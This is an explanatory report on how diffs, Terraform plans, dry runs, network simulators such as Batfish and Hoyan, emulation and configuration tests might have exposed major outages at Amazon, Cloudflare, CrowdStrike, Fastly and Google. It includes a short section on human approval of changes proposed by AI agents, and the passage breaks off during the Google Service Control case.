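# Would previewing configuration changes have prevented major infrastructure outages?

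## What does a preview of a configuration change show?

Cloud platforms, telephone networks and large websites run on software whose behaviour depends on settings, such as which machines take traffic, who may read a database, and which routes a network offers to the rest of the internet. A configuration change alters those settings but not the program code. Many of the largest outages began with a configuration change that somebody had approved, usually after looking at a preview. The preview might be the changed lines of text, a tool's list of the actions it was about to take or, more rarely, a calculation of how the whole system would behave afterwards. AI agents now propose changes to live systems as well, and a common safeguard is to show a person the proposal and wait for approval, which can only prevent harm that the preview makes visible.

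### Why configuration travels faster than code

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services, loosely defines configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior". Code usually changes in small steps, with reviews and tests along the way, but changing a single configuration option can dramatically alter what a system does, often in an environment that is untested or even impossible to test. For example, one bad firewall rule can lock engineers out of their own system.

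Operators keep configuration separate from code mainly for speed. In Meta's podcast episode *Configurations* (2026), Meta engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano explain that a new setting regularly reaches every server the company runs in five seconds or less, while new code goes out every few hours. That speed lets engineers switch something off at once during an incident. Some settings also control a library shared by all the services behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so they cannot wait for each service's own release. But a bad value spreads just as fast. Romano estimates that people and automation together make thousands to tens of thousands of changes an hour, and he expects AI to multiply that number by two or three or more.

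Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, also released code slowly and configuration quickly. Its *Code Orange* (2025), written after two global outages in three weeks, describes how the company released software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds. A follow-up in May 2026 reported that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually too, so the speed of configuration releases is at least partly Cloudflare's choice.

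### Control planes and routes

Many of the worst outages involve the control plane, the part of a system that decides routes, placement and settings. The rest of the system follows those decisions to carry users' traffic. In a router, the control plane exchanges information with other routers and fills in a table of where to send packets, and the forwarding hardware looks up each packet in that table. Traffic can keep flowing for a while on the last good table after the control plane stops, but if the table is wrong, even healthy hardware sends packets to the wrong place.

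The entries in those tables that direct traffic between networks come from the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses BGP to announce to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. A network that withdraws its announcements becomes unreachable from the rest of the internet within minutes, even if all its servers are running normally. If those servers include the ones that answer queries for the network's names in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses, people also cannot look up the service's address.

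Large operators also run BGP inside their own networks, between data centres. Each router's configuration contains policies, which are rules for accepting, preferring and passing on announcements. Many routers apply the first rule that matches, so moving a line can change the outcome. Deleting a filter can do as much damage, because it could let in the full internet table of roughly a million routes, and many routers inside a network have room for far fewer.

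### Diffs and rule checks

The simplest preview is the diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a text. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this for configuration files. It marks each parameter in the new version as an addition if the old version lacks it, or as a modification if its value has changed. It then marks parameters that appear only in the old version as deletions. The diff doesn't take into account the program that will read the file, the machines that will receive it or the traffic they carry, so the reader has to work out the effects from memory.

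People often edit source code that generates the configuration machines read. Meta's engineers, for example, mostly write Python, which generates the data files that services use. Ranković and colleagues note that the company reviews both the source and the generated files, which is sensible because changing one line of source can change a lot of output. Other configuration is generated without anyone editing it. The first of the two Cloudflare outages began with an automatic update to the company's bot detection system. Even if there is a diff of such an update, no one may read it.

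Rule checks add a second input, a list of conditions that the new file must meet. They return only a pass or a failure, so they are more a filter before a preview than a preview themselves. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines, checks every submitted setting against a schema, a formal description of which fields exist and what type of value each one takes. Text in a number field produces an error. According to the Kubernetes project, the server can respond to a misspelled field name by rejecting the request, accepting it with a warning, or silently dropping the unknown field, depending on the validation level the sender chooses. The standard command-line tool selects rejection, but other tools may not.

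A configuration file can satisfy its schema and still make no sense. Google's chapter calls checking for this semantic validation, and its examples are a directory that does not exist and a request for a thousand times more memory than the machine has, because somebody got the units wrong. Such checks catch real mistakes, but only ones that somebody anticipated. Ranković and colleagues use a classification from Facebook's engineers, which covers common errors, such as typos and out-of-range values; subtle errors, such as ones that slow a service down; and valid changes that expose bugs in the software. Ranković and colleagues aim their schemas mainly at typos and out-of-range values, and they acknowledge that failures will still happen when "a valid configuration revealed existing software bugs".

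### Plans and dry runs

A plan goes further than a diff by accounting for the system's current state. The best-known example comes from Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that creates and changes cloud resources to match a text configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of remote objects, compares it with the configuration, and proposes actions that would make the two match. The output lists what Terraform would create, update, replace or destroy.

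HashiCorp warns that an edit may have a different final effect from the one a Terraform plan showed if other changes are made in the meantime. A plan can also be incomplete or wrong if it is run with the option that skips reading live state. Another option limits the plan to chosen resources and whatever they depend on. If a team saves a plan and later applies it, Terraform carries out only the actions in that plan. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* adds that Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for further approval, so whoever reviews the saved plan is the last person to check the changes before they are made.

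Kubernetes has a counterpart called server-side dry run. As with a real request, the server fills in defaults, merges the edit with the existing object, and runs the admission controllers, which are programs that may rewrite or reject a request. It then stops without storing the result. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduced a companion command that compares the result with the existing object, because changes in a large object are hard to spot by eye. This diff is better than one made from the submitted file because it includes what the server adds.

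Even so, the dry run shows only the record that the server would store. In Kubernetes, other programs detect the new record after it is stored and carry out the change. According to the documentation of Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, those programs do not act during a dry run, no containers start, and nothing contacts external systems. Knative does not look up the program image named in the configuration, for instance, so a reference to an image that does not exist can pass the dry run and then fail in production.

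### An example: encrypting a database

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database on Amazon's RDS service, and an auditor asks for encryption. An engineer adds two lines to the Terraform configuration. The diff looks like this:

```diff
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine            = "postgres"
+  storage_encrypted = true
+  kms_key_id        = var.orders_key
 }
```

Most reviewers would read this as a security improvement and approve it. Terraform's plan for the same edit, abridged, would look roughly like this:

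```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example:5432" -> (known after apply)
      + kms_key_id        = "arn:aws:kms:..."  # forces replacement
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true      # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol "-/+" means that Terraform will destroy the database and create a new one in its place. The reason is an Amazon rule that the diff does not show. AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* explains that a customer can encrypt a database only when creating it and cannot change its key later. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* says that when a service does not allow an update in place, Terraform by default destroys the old object before creating its replacement. The new database would contain no orders. The safe method is to take a snapshot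 of the database, make an encrypted copy of the snapshot and restore a new database from that copy.

In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user had added only the first of those two lines and was alarmed that Terraform planned to destroy the database. A setting called `prevent_destroy` turned the plan into an error. HashiCorp suggests that setting for databases, but it gives no protection if someone deletes the whole entry, because the setting is deleted too. The user's configuration also told Amazon to skip the final snapshot when deleting the database, so if the deletion had gone ahead, there might have been no last copy to restore.

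The plan is a large improvement on the diff, but it is still a list of actions on objects. A reader has to know already that this object holds data Terraform will not restore, because the summary line would look the same for a disposable test machine.

The plan also doesn't show load or duration. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances* recommends allowing five to seven minutes to create a database, which takes 4 minutes and 28 seconds in its sample output. Terraform doesn't calculate whether that means five minutes of failed orders on a quiet night or on the busiest day of the year. The plan also omits dependents outside the configuration, such as a billing program with the old database address typed into its own settings.

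The new address is blank in the plan, marked "known after apply". *Resource instance change lifecycle*, a HashiCorp design document for Terraform, gives two reasons a value may be unknown: the remote system chooses it during the apply step, or it depends on another resource that is not yet known. A plan can also hide values on purpose. In HashiCorp's tutorial on plans, the edit that forces a replacement involves a secret, and the output shows only "(sensitive value)" in place of the change. The plan also doesn't show when a change will take effect. In the RDS tutorial, the reader increases a database's storage and applies the change successfully, but it is still pending afterwards, because by default Amazon waits until the next maintenance window to make any change that could degrade service.

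### Simulation and the canary

A simulation uses a model to calculate how the whole system will behave, given its configuration and assumptions about traffic, failures and what neighbouring networks will announce. Unlike a plan for a single resource, it can show effects on parts of the system outside the edited configuration. However, it will miss failures caused by bugs in the real router software that the model doesn't reproduce. Emulation reduces this problem by running the actual control software on virtual machines, but it doesn't reproduce production's hardware or full traffic.

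The accuracy of a rehearsal also depends on how closely the test environment matches production. InfoQ's *Configuration as a Control Plane* describes a January 2025 outage of Google's messaging service, Pub/Sub, in which a change that wrongly restricted permissions passed testing because the test and production environments were configured differently.

Unlike a preview, a canary exposes real users to the change. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a change that engineers apply to one part of a running service for a limited time and evaluate there before going further. Engineers test on live traffic because, as Google argues, test environments never match production exactly and some defects appear only under real traffic. A canary therefore limits the harm from a faulty change but doesn't prevent it. If a faulty release fails 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of traffic,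 1% of all requests fail until an engineer or an automated system reverses the change.

### Three grades for an outage

A postmortem is an operator's or regulator's published account of how an outage began, spread and ended. Most describe the triggering change in enough detail to work out the earliest point at which someone could have seen the harm. This report grades twenty published outages by that point. An outage counts as visible in the text if an engineer who knew the system could have seen the harm from the changed lines alone. It counts as visible in computed effects if the lines looked harmless but a plan or simulation, using information available at the time, would have shown the damage. The remaining outages are visible only in operation, because the harm depended on something that no preview of the change would have contained, such as a hidden bug or real load.

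The grading involves some judgement. A specialist in Amazon's databases would see the replacement in the two added lines above, but most reviewers would not, so that edit belongs under computed effects. A rule check that needs only the file counts as text. The grades also favour previews, because a simulation counts even if the operator had never built one, and an outage can count as visible in the text even if every reviewer missed it.

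### When an AI agent proposes the change

An approval-gated agent is an AI system that proposes actions on real systems and carries them out only after a person approves. Microsoft's *Run modes*, part of the documentation for an agent that manages systems on Azure, shows an example approval request. The agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes to restart it, mentions a possible 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and offers Approve and Deny buttons. The person sees the agent's own summary rather than a diff, a plan or a simulation, and the example gives no source for the downtime figure. Microsoft advises teams to start in this mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then let the agent act alone on the kinds of proposal they consistently approve.

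Pulumi, which makes a tool comparable to Terraform, gives reviewers more information. In Pulumi's *Run previews*, an agent that has edited the code can run a preview, which lists the planned changes to resources without applying them. People review the code and the preview before merging, and the team's normal deployment process then applies the change. The preview is a computed plan with the usual gaps.

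Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can preview a change with its own credentials can also make that change. The software around the agent has to enforce any requirement to wait for a person.

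## Which outages would a better preview have caught?

One outage at Amazon, one at CrowdStrike and three at Cloudflare began with changes that looked routine. A better preview would have exposed the harm in all five. In three, an expert could also have found the fault by reading the change, but nobody did in time.

### Deleted lines and empty values

In each region of its cloud, Amazon runs a fleet of servers that answer DNS queries from customers' machines. One setting specifies the minimum number of healthy servers in the fleet. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 DNS Resolution Issues* (2018), a configuration update on 22 November 2018 incorrectly removed that setting for the Seoul region. The software then used a very low default, and healthy servers dropped out of service until too few remained to handle the queries. From 8:19 to 9:43 a.m., customers' machines in Seoul had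 trouble looking up names, although their network connections still worked. The Next Web's *Amazon Web Services outage forces major cryptocurrency exchanges offline* (2018) named Upbit and Coinone among the affected services. An alarm alerted Amazon's engineers within two minutes, but they did not find the cause until 8:48 and took another 15 minutes to stop the loss of servers.

A diff of that update would have shown the deleted line but not the default that replaced it. A preview that fills in defaults, as Kubernetes' server-side dry run does, would have shown the minimum dropping to a very low value. A rule that every region must set a sufficient minimum would also have stopped the update, and AWS added such a check afterwards. Checking that rule requires only the configuration file, so the Seoul outage counts as visible in the text. AWS also decided to limit how much healthy capacity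 can leave service in an hour, which helps even if a bad value passes the check.

Cloudflare's outage of 17 July 2020 began when engineers mistakenly removed a condition from a routing policy. Trouble on a link between Newark and Chicago had caused congestion between Atlanta and Washington, and the engineers wanted to take some traffic off Atlanta. The policy consisted of terms, each with conditions and actions. The term they edited selected routes on a list of local addresses, gave them a preference of 200 and announced them to the other backbone routers. Their one-line change deactivated only the list, when they should have deactivated the whole term (Cloudflare, 2020).

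A term with no conditions matches everything, so the Atlanta router began announcing all its routes with a preference of 200. In other cities, Cloudflare's routers gave the routes to their own local servers a preference of 100, and BGP routers choose the route with the higher number. Traffic meant for servers in London or Dallas therefore went to Atlanta and overwhelmed the router there. Traffic across Cloudflare's network fell by about half, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

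The diff contained neither of the two preference values, but it did show that the edit switched off a condition inside a term and left the term active. A check of the file alone could reject any term that accepts routes unconditionally, so this outage also counts as visible in the text. However, someone would have had to simulate the network to see how much traffic was at stake.

Cloudflare made nearly the same mistake again in January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, describe how the company's automation removed a list of Bogotá addresses from nine routing policies on a router in Miami. They concede that the diff "looks innocent at a glance". The remaining condition matched every route of type "internal", which on that make of router includes all routes learned from the rest of Cloudflare's backbone. For 25 minutes, the router announced routes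 to outside networks that should have stayed internal. Cloudflare is now adding an automatic check for "empty or erroneous policy terms". A search for empty terms would have caught the 2020 change but not this one, because a condition remained. To catch this one, the check would also have to work out which routes that condition matched.

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 came from an empty value in a query. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked, and Cloudflare wanted to automate the job. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new cleanup task asked an internal service for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but left blank the parameter that would have selected them. The service ignored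 the blank parameter and returned every customer prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. Many customers could restore service from a control panel, but engineers had to restore around 300 prefixes that had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

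This was a borderline configuration change, because the faulty part was new program code that edited configuration. The code was part of Code Orange, Cloudflare's programme to make its configuration changes safer. Reviewers and testers had concentrated on the steps a customer would follow rather than on a task acting without a customer's request, and the mock data in the test environment was not realistic enough to reveal the fault. A plan that ran the query against live data, without deleting anything, would have listed thousands of prefixes that no customer had asked to remove, so the outage counts as visible in computed effects. Since the task ran regularly, a single preview at release would not have made later runs safe. Cloudflare plans an automatic cut-off for changes that spread too fast or too broadly.

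### How moving one line withdraws a route

Cloudflare's outage of June 2022 involved no missing value at all. Its cause was the order of the terms in a routing policy. Here is an invented policy with four terms:

```
term SERVERS     routes on the internal-servers list   accept
term CUSTOMERS   routes on the customer-sites list     accept
term DNS         routes on the dns-resolvers list      accept
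term OTHERS      any route                             reject
```

As on many real routers, the first term that matches a route decides whether the router announces it. Now suppose an engineer moves the first term to the end:

```diff
-term SERVERS     routes on the internal-servers list   accept
 term CUSTOMERS   routes on the customer-sites list     accept
 term DNS         routes on the dns-resolvers list      accept
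 term OTHERS      any route                             reject
+term SERVERS     routes on the internal-servers list   accept
```

The deleted line and the added line are identical, so the change looks like tidying up. A preview of the policy's behaviour would look quite different:

| Route | First match before | First match after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 (internal servers) | SERVERS, accept | OTHERS, reject | Withdrawn |
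| 203.0.113.0/24 (a customer's site) | CUSTOMERS, accept | CUSTOMERS, accept | None |
| 198.51.100.0/24 (DNS resolvers) | DNS, accept | DNS, accept | None |

The router can no longer reach the SERVERS term, because OTHERS rejects everything first. Moving SERVERS only two places down, to just below DNS, would have changed nothing, since no route is on more than one list. Most moves are similarly harmless. To spot the bad one, a reader has to notice an unchanged line, remember that it matches every route, and work through the policy again in the new order.

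The real diff was harder to read. *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) reproduces it in full. Cloudflare was adding informational labels to some of its routes, and on most routers the diff contained only those additions. In 19 data centres with a newer design, the change also reordered the policy's terms on a central layer of routers. The diff marked ten terms with an exclamation mark to indicate that their order had changed, but it did not show their contents. The two terms for "site-local" routes, which Cloudflare's servers need to reach each other and customers' own servers, were now below one called REJECT-THE-REST.

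Those 19 data centres made up 4% of Cloudflare's network, but the outage affected 50% of all requests. It lasted from 06:27 to 07:42, partly because engineers overwrote one another's fixes. The change had gone through a dry run and a review by several engineers. Cloudflare had also rolled it out in steps since 03:56, but every earlier step went to locations with the older design, where the change was harmless.

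This outage was visible in the text by the definition used for the grades, because the names and new order of the terms were enough to reveal the problem. A simple check could flag any term that comes after an unconditional rejection. Several reviewers still approved the text. A short list of withdrawn routes would have been much harder to overlook.

### Simulating the network

A control-plane simulator can produce that list for a whole network. Batfish, one of the best-known, needs no copy of the network's hardware. Such tools work roughly as follows:

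1. The simulator reads the configuration of every router and translates it into a common model. It adds the links between routers and the routes that outside networks announce.
2. Each simulated router applies its policies to the routes it knows and passes the accepted ones to its neighbours. The neighbours apply their own policies, choose the best route to each destination and pass it on.
3. The simulator repeats this until the routers' tables stop changing.
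4. It follows packets through the finished tables to find out where they would go. If it also has records of real traffic, it can add up the load on each link.

In the June 2022 case, the second step would have shown the site-local routes disappearing. In the Atlanta case, the second step would have shown the routes spreading with a preference of 200, and the fourth step would have shown traffic from other cities converging on one router.

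Fogel, Fung and colleagues (2015), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, first evaluated Batfish by checking the configurations of two large university networks against three correctness properties. They found many violations of each, and the operators confirmed that most were configuration errors. This shows that the tool finds real mistakes, but not how many outages it would prevent. Speed limited Batfish at first, but Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report that it became three orders of magnitude faster and could analyse thousands of devices within minutes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *S2*, note that existing verifiers could not handle cloud networks with more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, so they spread the calculation over many machines.

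Alibaba has published more evidence from daily use than the Batfish developers have. Its simulator, Hoyan, has checked changes to the network between the company's data centres since 2018. Hoyan is most useful when the danger is in a configuration line that the change doesn't edit. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to change the priority value of manually configured routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. These routers use the route with the lowest value. Two old routers gave routes learned through BGP a value of 30, so after the change those routes would have displaced the manual ones. The diff would have looked the same on every router and would not have shown the 30. Hoyan found the problem before the operators made the change.

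A simulator needs an accurate model of each router, and manufacturers interpret the same protocols differently. For example, some routers accept a route that matches no term in a policy, while others reject it. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of simulated results that matched the real routing tables. At first, Hoyan's accuracy was 50% or lower for half of the address blocks. The developers then continuously compared its predictions with the live network and corrected the model wherever they differed. Six months later, 95% of address blocks had perfect accuracy. However, this method can detect an unexpected behavior only after a device in the live network has exhibited it, so the model may still be wrong about features the company has never used.

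*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same system, describes its use on a network with more than 2,000 routers, millions of address blocks and billions of traffic flows. The simulator builds a base model each day. When an operator proposes a change, the simulator applies the new commands to that model, calculates routes and traffic loads, and compares them with the operator's stated intent. The check takes minutes. Operators submit tens of requests a week by hand, and automated systems submit hundreds.

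Misconfiguration once caused 56% of incidents on Alibaba's network and now causes 5%. This is a before-and-after comparison of shares, so other improvements may explain part of the drop. The remaining 5% comes from settings that Hoyan does not model, such as maximum packet size.

Yuan and colleagues also classify the risky changes that Hoyan caught in 2024. Incorrect commands accounted for 37.5%, flaws in the design of the change for 34.4%, and existing misconfigurations that the change would have activated for 15.6%. Network faults, such as failed links that would have left too little capacity, made up 6.3%. The percentages suggest a total of only about 32 cases, so they are a rough guide. A diff would not show existing misconfigurations or network faults, which together account for more than a fifth of the catches.

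One of the incorrect commands had a single wrong word. An operator wanted to move traffic for certain IPv6 addresses to another internet provider, but typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". With that command, this manufacturer's routers checked only the older IPv4 addresses and let all IPv6 routes through. Hoyan confirmed that the intended traffic would move, but also calculated that the links to the new provider would be overloaded, which helped the operator find the mistake. A model that did not include this manufacturer-specific behavior would have missed it.

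### Comparing behaviour before and after

Simulating a large network produces more output than anyone can read. Alibaba's engineers used to simulate the network before and after a change, group traffic with identical paths, and inspect every group whose path had changed. According to *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the list could contain from tens of entries to more than 10,000, and an experienced engineer could check only tens a day, so some teams had to inspect a sample.

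The paper follows one change through this process. Engineers wanted traffic between two regions to stop passing through a third. Their first attempt did nothing, because routers in the third region had a preference setting that the engineers did not know about. The second attempt changed the traffic's path, but a typo also diverted unrelated traffic. The third attempt fixed the typo, but the engineers then noticed that an old error in another setting was still sending the original traffic through one group of routers in the third region. They had missed this in the second attempt, among 46 groups of changed paths. The fourth attempt worked, after three weeks.

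In relational verification, the engineer states how the two simulations should differ. The engineer uses a language called Rela to write which paths should change and how, and that everything else should stay the same. Rela turns the statement and both sets of paths into finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject sequences of, in this case, routers. It then checks whether the automata match and lists every path that breaks the statement. The statement for the three-week change was about ten lines long. When Rela was run on the second attempt, it reported both errors at once.

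Xu and colleagues tested Rela on every change that the network's technical committee had reviewed as complex and high-risk between June 2023 and January 2024, a set of several dozen at most. Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten terms. It checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes, on top of the 140 minutes needed to simulate the network before and after a change. These figures measure convenience and speed, and the paper doesn't report what share of faulty changes Rela caught. It does mention changes that engineers expected to have no effect on traffic but that could have caused an outage.

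Half of the changes could be checked by specifying only that no path should change. That check would have fitted Cloudflare's June 2022 change exactly, because Cloudflare meant only to add labels. A simulator that covered the newer data centres would have shown the site-local routes disappearing, and the change would have failed the check.

But the person who writes the statement can also make a mistake. In a case reported by Yuan and colleagues, an operator described the intended effect correctly but left out the line requiring everything else to stay the same. The change passed Hoyan's check but disrupted other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. Alibaba now adds that line by default.

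### Running the real router software

Emulation avoids most of the guesswork about device quirks by running the manufacturers' own software. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Microsoft's emulator, which starts a virtual copy of each network device, connects the copies exactly as in production, and then loads the production configurations. Engineers can apply a proposed change to the emulated network, watch the routers exchange routes, and disconnect a link or crash a device to see what happens.

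The published results are old and fairly informal. Data Center Knowledge reported that Microsoft had used the CrystalNet emulator in production for six months. Before moving data centres to new regional networks, engineers tested their tools and scripts on the emulator and found more than 50 bugs, several of which could have caused an outage. Microsoft did not replay a fixed set of past outages, so we can't calculate from these results what share the emulator would have caught.

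Microsoft had a particular reason to want previews that run real router software. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), human error caused only 6% of the company's outages, and its emulator, CrystalNet, was meant to prevent nearly 70% of the bugs that cause downtime. Batfish's *Validating the validator* (2020) attributes 50–80% of outages to configuration errors. Microsoft lists configuration errors separately from human errors, so this range conflicts less with the 6% figure than it seems to. Still, an operator whose routers often have software bugs will gain more from emulation than one whose main problem is mistyped policies.

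Emulation also costs more than simulation. In 2020, Ye and colleagues estimated that emulating a single data centre cost about $100 an hour, and they expected wide-area networks to cost more. They also could not get virtual versions of all their routers from the manufacturers. Alibaba therefore chose simulation for its routine checks.

### CrowdStrike and tests in the real program

CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024 is the clearest case for running the real software in a preview. The company's security program, Falcon, includes a component called a sensor that runs on each customer's computer. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends sensors data files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour, and a program inside the sensor, the Content Interpreter, reads them.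 The company classes these files as configuration data.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. A definitions file gave patterns of a certain type 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released Channel File 291 with a pattern that specified something in that field. When Windows next notified the sensor of communication between programs, the interpreter tried to read a value past the end of its list in memory and crashed the computer.

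The update crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024). Ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

The file passed CrowdStrike's automatic Content Validator, which checked it against a definitions file that listed 21 fields instead of the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. The validator therefore relied on the same wrong field count as the pattern. A faulty checking tool also failed to stop the command that caused Facebook's 2021 outage. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had used the real interpreter, but with wildcards in the last field, so they did not expose the mismatch. The company ran such tests once for each new type of pattern, not for every new pattern. It also released the file without a staged rollout.

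A diff of the new file would have shown an ordinary-looking pattern, and a simulation based on the definitions file would have repeated the validator's mistake. But loading the file into the actual sensor on one test machine would probably have crashed the machine as soon as two programs communicated. The outage therefore counts as visible in computed effects, if a trial run with the real program counts as a simulation. This grade is the most debatable of the five because the harm depended on a hidden bug. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern and releases it in stages. It has also added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list.

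Researchers had described a general form of this test four years earlier. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, start from the fact that large programs already have thousands of automated tests, which usually run with default or invented settings. Their "ctests" run the same tests with the settings that engineers are about to deploy. The method has three main steps:

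1. A tool changes how the tests read their settings, so that it can insert new values.
2. It tries several valid values and discards any combination of test and setting where the test only works with one particular value.
3. When an engineer proposes a change, the tool runs the tests that use the changed settings. If one fails, the change doesn't go out.

In one example, an engineer changes a setting in the database HBase from 0.1 to 2. HBase accepts the new value even though the setting should be between 0 and 1, and the change slows the system down. A ctest fails with this value because HBase computes the wrong number of workers.

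Sun and colleagues generated 7,974 ctests for five open-source cloud systems and reproduced 64 real failures from the projects' bug trackers. They used only tests that existed in the affected versions, so none had been written in response to the failures. The ctests caught 51 failures automatically and 62 after the researchers made small edits to some tests. In 13 of the 64 cases, a valid setting had exposed a bug in the program, as in CrowdStrike's outage. Ctests caught 11 of these. The two existing techniques that the researchers compared with ctests could not detect any, because they examined only the settings.

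The 97% catch rate is probably too optimistic for everyday use, because it covers failures the researchers could reproduce, in mature programs with extensive tests. In a second experiment they inserted 1,055 deliberate errors, and the unedited ctests missed 28% of them. In about three-quarters of the misses, the tests either didn't trigger the harmful effect or didn't check for it, and many of those effects were on performance. In the rest, the program corrected or hid the error, so there was nothing to observe.

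A ctest would have caught CrowdStrike's error only if some existing test had sent a realistic event through the interpreter. CrowdStrike had such tests, but to catch the error they needed to run with the new file instead of the one with wildcards. Cloudflare could have tested its February 2026 cleanup task with the real service and a realistic set of prefixes. A test with a stand-in for the service would have missed the fault if the stand-in had treated the blank value as the programmer intended.

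### Language models as configuration checkers

A language model can check a configuration change without anyone first writing a rule for it. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Ciri, a checker that asks a model to find mistakes in a configuration file or diff. Ciri's prompt includes a few examples of correct and incorrect settings and extracts from the program's code. Ciri asks the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer.

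The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024 on ten open-source systems. Ciri found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations when it used the best model, Claude 3 Opus. It did worse on settings that depended on one another or on the program's version. It also did worse on obscure settings than on popular ones, which matters because operators like Cloudflare and CrowdStrike run many internal systems that a model's public training text would barely cover.

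Today's models are far stronger, so Ciri's catch rate is a poor guide to what a checker could do now. Like Ciri, though, a newer model can reason only about what it receives. It might well notice a term below REJECT-THE-REST in a diff, but to find CrowdStrike's mismatch, it would also need the sensor's code, where the number was 20. Lian and colleagues also deliberately left out errors that depend on the surrounding environment and bugs that a valid setting triggers.

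Language models may also help people use simulators. Yuan and colleagues suggest using the models to complete and correct operators' statements of intent, such as the one that left out "everything else should stay the same". The model could supply a check that the operator had forgotten, but the simulator would still calculate the effects.

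## Why do valid changes set off failures that no diff shows?

CrowdStrike's crash came from a latent defect, a bug already present in running software that does nothing until some input or load triggers it. The sensor had carried its bug for five months before a file triggered it. Five more outages, at Fastly, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, began similarly, when a change that looked acceptable triggered a bug nobody knew about. In a sixth, which took down Microsoft 365 in November 2026, several ordinary conditions together triggered a defect under heavy load, and the system's automatic recovery spread the damage.

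Latent defects survive testing because there are too many combinations of settings to try. A program with only 30 on-off settings has more than a billion configurations, and large services have thousands of settings. Engineers usually test new code with the settings in use at the time. Later, when someone proposes a new setting, a validator checks it alone. A bug that needs both the new code and the new setting can pass both checks, because nobody has run the two together.

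### Fastly: one customer's valid setting

Fastly runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites on servers near their visitors. Customers can change how those servers handle their own sites. Rockwell explains in *Summary of June 8 outage* that on 12 May 2021 Fastly began releasing software with a bug that only a specific customer configuration could trigger, under specific circumstances. For 27 days no customer had that configuration. Early on 8 June, one customer made a valid change that met all the conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors.

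Only the customer could have approved this change, and they would have seen an ordinary edit to one site's settings. Nothing in the edit concerned other customers, but they shared the servers running the faulty software. A validator would also have accepted the edit, because the setting was allowed. Fastly's own testing had missed the bug before the release, and Rockwell did not yet know why.

Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute, at 09:48 UTC, when it was already global. Engineers took another 39 minutes to identify the customer's configuration. They disabled it, and 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes of the start. They began releasing a fix for the bug that evening. Rockwell writes that "we should have anticipated it", which is a fair criticism of Fastly's testing but would be unfair if applied to the customer.

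Loading the new configuration onto a single test server might have reproduced the failure. But Rockwell doesn't describe the setting or the circumstances, so it is unclear whether the test would also have needed particular traffic. The outage therefore counts as visible only in operation.

### Google: blank fields in a quota policy

Service Control is the program that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota. In late May 2025, Google added code to it for extra quota checks. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google released this code region by region, as it normally does with new code. The faulty part ran only if a policy triggered it, and no policy did yet, so the rollout reached every region without executing the lines that would later fail.

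On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change that called for the new checks entered the database tables that Service Control reads. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* notes that Google built this database, Spanner, to copy data between data centres around the world in real time. Within seconds every region had the new policy, including some fields unintentionally left blank. The new code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed. After each restart it read the same policy and crashed again.

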